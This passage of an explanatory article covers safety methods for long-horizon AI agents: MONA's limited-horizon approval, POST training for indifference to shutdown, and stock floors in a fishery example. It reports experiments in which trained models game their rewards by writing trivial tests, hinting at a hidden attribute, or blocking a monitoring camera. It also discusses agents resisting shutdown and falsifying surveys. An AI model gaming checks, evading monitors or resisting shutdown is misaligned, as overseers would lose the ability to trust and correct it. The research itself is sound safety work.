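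The paper also proves that an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while an agent under MONA has an incentive to control only the current step's state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

### Tests on code, loans and a small grid

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another model graded whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and scored points for each of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. Nobody graded whether the tests covered the whole problem, so writing weak tests made the second step easier.

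Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already good at programming problems and training would otherwise have had little to improve. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with the same rewards.

After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA model on the tests it had written but lower on hidden, high-quality tests. The MONA model, whose reward for writing tests did not depend on how its program later performed, wrote a program that sorted the list.

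Another experiment used invented loan applications in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

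In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's judgement with a measured outcome. They let a fixed model finish the task and used its score as approval. The system learned to steer the fixed model through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned, so approval has to depend on how good a step looks before its outcome is known.

The longest tasks took place on a 4-by-4 grid, where an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers based the approval score on a plan that pushes in only one box, and in some runs they added random noise to the score.

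With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without hacking.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact rates from the data that the MONA team released for a neural-network version. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%. After MONA, it did the intended task in 99.9% of runs and never blocked the camera to hack the reward.

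Those rates depend on a perfect overseer, which was possible only because the researchers could calculate the right answer. Heath therefore trained simple classifiers to replace it. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The agent may have avoided reward hacking only because it had learned very little.

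### What the method costs

A MONA system will almost always collect less reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because ordinary training maximises the total reward over the whole task and MONA does not. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so MONA would have had difficulty finding it. MONA could miss an unusual conservation plan for the same reason, even if the plan would be excellent for later people.

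How much performance a system loses by having a short horizon depends on the approval it receives for each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of what the step makes possible. If the approval instead equals the value of having some expert finish the task from that point, the system does at least as well as that expert.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind advise developers to improve monitoring of today's systems first, and to reserve MONA's limited horizons for much more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They would also combine MONA with scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided, because MONA does not address cheating within a single step.

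They also state that the method gives no guarantee. A step that looks good by itself may happen to set up a later trick. An agent may also have learned goals that its training did not reward and choose a step that commits its later selves to them. Lengthening the horizon doesn't always raise the reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible reward, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

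### Approving a century

The ban on using real outcomes makes little difference when the outcomes are a century away, because nobody training a forest program can wait to see them. The overseer has to rely on forecasts, and how the overseer makes them affects safety.

Suppose the overseer scores each felling by letting the program manage a simulated forest for 300 years. The program can then score well by using tricks that take centuries to work in the simulator, much as it could under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues put this method near the unsafe end of the range of methods they compare, although it doesn't reward tricks that depend on something the simulator leaves out. They consider it safer for overseers to predict how they would manage the forest themselves after the felling, but this limits the program to plans that the overseers could carry out.

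Small errors in approval can also add up. If the patient fishery overseer, with a discount rate of 0.1%, always predicts next year's stock 1% too low, the program leaves 315 tonnes instead of 483. If the predictions are 3% too low, it leaves nothing, because the error cancels all the growth that makes leaving fish worthwhile. Predicting 1% too high does less harm. The program leaves about 650 tonnes, and later catches are 9% below the largest sustainable catch.

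With monthly steps, an error of only 0.25% a month would wipe out the fish. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to choose steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage. In the fishery, shorter steps make each mistake smaller but require much more accurate approval.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's third theorem implies that a patient agent with complete preferences will give something up to influence its own shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by training agents to have incomplete preferences. They call the condition POST, for preferences only between same-length trajectories, where a trajectory is a whole run from start to shutdown.

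Under POST, an agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but never between runs of different lengths. The agent prefers run A to run B if it always picks A, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

The agent can still discount. With γ = 0.95, it prefers finishing a job at step 2 of a ten-step run to finishing it at step 8, so it works promptly. It has no preference between either of these runs and a twenty-step run.

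To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues used small grids with coins to collect and a button that postponed the end of the run. In their main example, pressing it extended the run from 4 steps to 8. An agent went through the same grid 64 times in a row and could not tell which attempt it was on. Collecting a coin of value c on attempt i earned

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length as the current one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9.

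The formula gives the agent more reward for varying the length of its runs. With two possible lengths, the agent's reward on its second run is multiplied by 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and by 1.05 if it switches. After ten short runs, the multiplier is 0.59 for another short run and 1.69 for a long one. The agent cannot alternate between lengths because it cannot count its runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability and to collect as much as possible in either case.

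They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an even split, and measured usefulness as the share of the coin value available at its chosen length that an agent collected.

| | Ordinary reward | POST reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Usefulness | 0.94 | 0.90 |

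The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time. The POST agents pressed it about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents did.

In real tasks, designers would not know m exactly. When Thornley and colleagues left it out, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent with that score chooses one of the lengths about 89% of the time.

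These agents moved around tiny grids and stored separate probabilities for each situation instead of using a neural network. They never faced a shutdown button that they could resist. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent willing to choose at random between two run lengths would be foolish to give anything up to make one of them more likely, so a capable agent trained in this way would not give anything up to avoid shutdown. They consider the argument plausible but somewhat speculative, and plan to test it.

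Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) restricts an agent's preferences about how long it runs, not about how long its effects last. Designers could let a fishery program prefer, among runs of ten years, those that leave more fish for people after its shutdown. They would need a separate discount rate for those people, because the yearly discount factor of 0.95 that makes the agent act promptly would give people a century away almost no weight.

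If POST worked as intended, the program would not give up anything to stop its owners from replacing it with a more impatient one, even though the replacement would be a large loss by its objective. It would also not keep itself running to protect later people.

A program that controls fishing rights might protect later people without prolonging its own run. Among ten-year runs, it could prefer one in which it signs away the rights for a century, so that its successor cannot use them. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) does not rule this out, because the runs are equally long.

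### Floors and rules against irreversible harm

Designers can also forbid certain results instead of weighing them. In the fishery, they could require the program to keep the stock at or above 40% of the largest stock the sea can support, so that nobody has to add up welfare over centuries.

| Planner | Stock without a floor | Stock with a 40% floor | Yearly catch with the floor, as a share of the largest sustainable catch |
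|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 0.1% a year | 48% | 48% | 99.9% |
| Discounts at 1.5% a year | 25% | 40% | 96% |
| Discounts at 3% a year | 0 | 40% | 96% |
| Counts only this year (γ = 0) | 0 | 40% | 96% |

The floor makes no difference to a planner with a discount rate below 0.6%, and it makes all more impatient planners behave alike. It also works well even when surveys are wrong. If they overstate the stock by 30%, the program fishes it down to 31%, and the yearly catch is still 85% of the maximum. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a similar rule, which he called a safe minimum standard, for resources that people could permanently destroy.

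A strict floor can forbid sensible exceptions. If people were starving, fishing the stock down from 40% to 39% would save lives, and the fish would recover in about 17 months once the catch stopped. A later version of the safe minimum standard allows exceptions when the cost of keeping to it is unacceptably high, but someone has to decide what is unacceptable.

A floor also doesn't help an AI choose among options above it. Strnad and colleagues rewarded a climate agent only for staying within limits, so it received the same reward for a thriving economy as for one that barely met the minimum.

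A rule against irreversible harm is more general, and it does not require anyone to know what later people will want. It works well for extinction, which is permanent. For a fishery, the rule might let the program reduce the stock only to a level from which it could recover to half of what the sea can hold once fishing stopped. Most damage other than extinction heals eventually, so the rule also needs a deadline for recovery.

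| Time allowed for recovery | Lowest stock the rule permits |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 32% |
| 50 years | 18% |
| 100 years | 5% |

The deadline is effectively a planning horizon, but a longer deadline gives less protection. A designer who set a 100-year deadline out of concern for the distant future would let the program take almost all the fish.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss limits on actions as an alternative to MONA, such as letting a program that manages a data centre act freely within a safe range. They think such limits suit well-understood settings, where designers know which actions are risky. In other settings, there are usually many ways to reach the same outcome, and listing them all is hard. A regulator can check a fish stock against a set number, but could not easily check whether a rule that later people must be no worse off is being met.

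A program could also get around the floor by falsifying the survey, much as the grid agent blocks the camera. A short horizon would not prevent this if the false survey allowed a larger catch in the same year.

### Overseers who are alive now

The people who approve a system's steps, design its rewards and set its floors are all alive today. If they care little about the distant future, their decisions can bring that impatience back into the system's behavior.

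The fishery shows that this objection applies fully to MONA. With γ = 0 and an overseer who discounts at 1.5%, the program leaves 250 tonnes, the same amount as a planner with that rate. An inspector who looked only at γ would miss the overseer's discount rate.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in today's chatbots. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training that relies on what users like at the moment and neglects what happens to them later. For example, users may rate a chatbot highly for doing their work while gradually losing the skill. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a slow loss of expertise.

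The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. It covers effects on present users and society, not on later generations. But if users' ratings miss harm to the users themselves within a year, there is little reason to expect the same ratings to reflect harm to people not yet born, since users can at least eventually notice harm to themselves and complain.

Denton and colleagues also warn that a longer horizon does not by itself fix the objective. Recommendation systems began by maximising clicks, and many platforms later switched to "long-term value". In practice this mostly meant how long users stayed, which measures the platform's success. Denton and colleagues want developers to state "whose welfare is being optimized, over what horizon". They add that overriding what users want now for the sake of their later welfare can be paternalistic.

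Their remedy is to use evidence in training about what happens to people over months and years. This conflicts with MONA, which works only if approval ignores the outcomes of the system's own actions. Developers could use studies of earlier systems to improve overseers' general forecasts, without rewarding particular actions for how they turned out. That would probably create a weaker incentive to manipulate outcomes, but nobody seems to have tested this approach.

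An overseer who is alive now need not be impatient about other people's welfare. In the surveys of economists and philosophers, zero was the most common answer for δ, the rate of pure time preference. A designer who sets the discount factor γ in an objective is also alive now, so both approaches depend on the judgement of present people. But γ is one visible number, while an overseer's time preference is spread over thousands of approvals.

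Developers could measure overseers' discount rates with the kind of test suggested for language models, which offers a choice between plans that differ only in when the benefits arrive. If the overseer is itself a language model, developers could state a discount rate in its instructions, though Fish and colleagues tested this only for choices about money.

The objection to POST is about who controls shutdown. Present owners could replace a program that takes account of later people with one that does not, and the better POST worked, the less the program would do to stop them.

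Impatient rule-makers would also set lower floors, but they lose little under a moderate one. Starting from 500 tonnes, a planner with a discount rate of 1.5% loses about 7% of the value of its preferred plan under a 40% floor. When judged at a rate of 0.1%, the loss from that planner's fishing falls from 22% to 3% under the same floor. People who disagree about discounting may therefore find it easier to agree on a floor than on a rate.

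Later governments can lower the floor, and a program that accepts shutdown would presumably accept the lower floor too. Designers could build a program that defended the floor against its owners, but that would give it a reason to resist them, which a short horizon was supposed to prevent.
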